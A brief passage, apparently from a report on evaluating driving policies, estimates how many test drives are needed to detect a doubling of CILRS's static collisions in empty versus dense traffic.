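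A tester would also need to run most of the retest's drives in light traffic, where failures are rare and the quotas place the fewest training scenes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of CILRS's static collisions at the 0.5% threshold, a tester would need about 2,900 drives per version in the empty town, but only about 230 in dense traffic.
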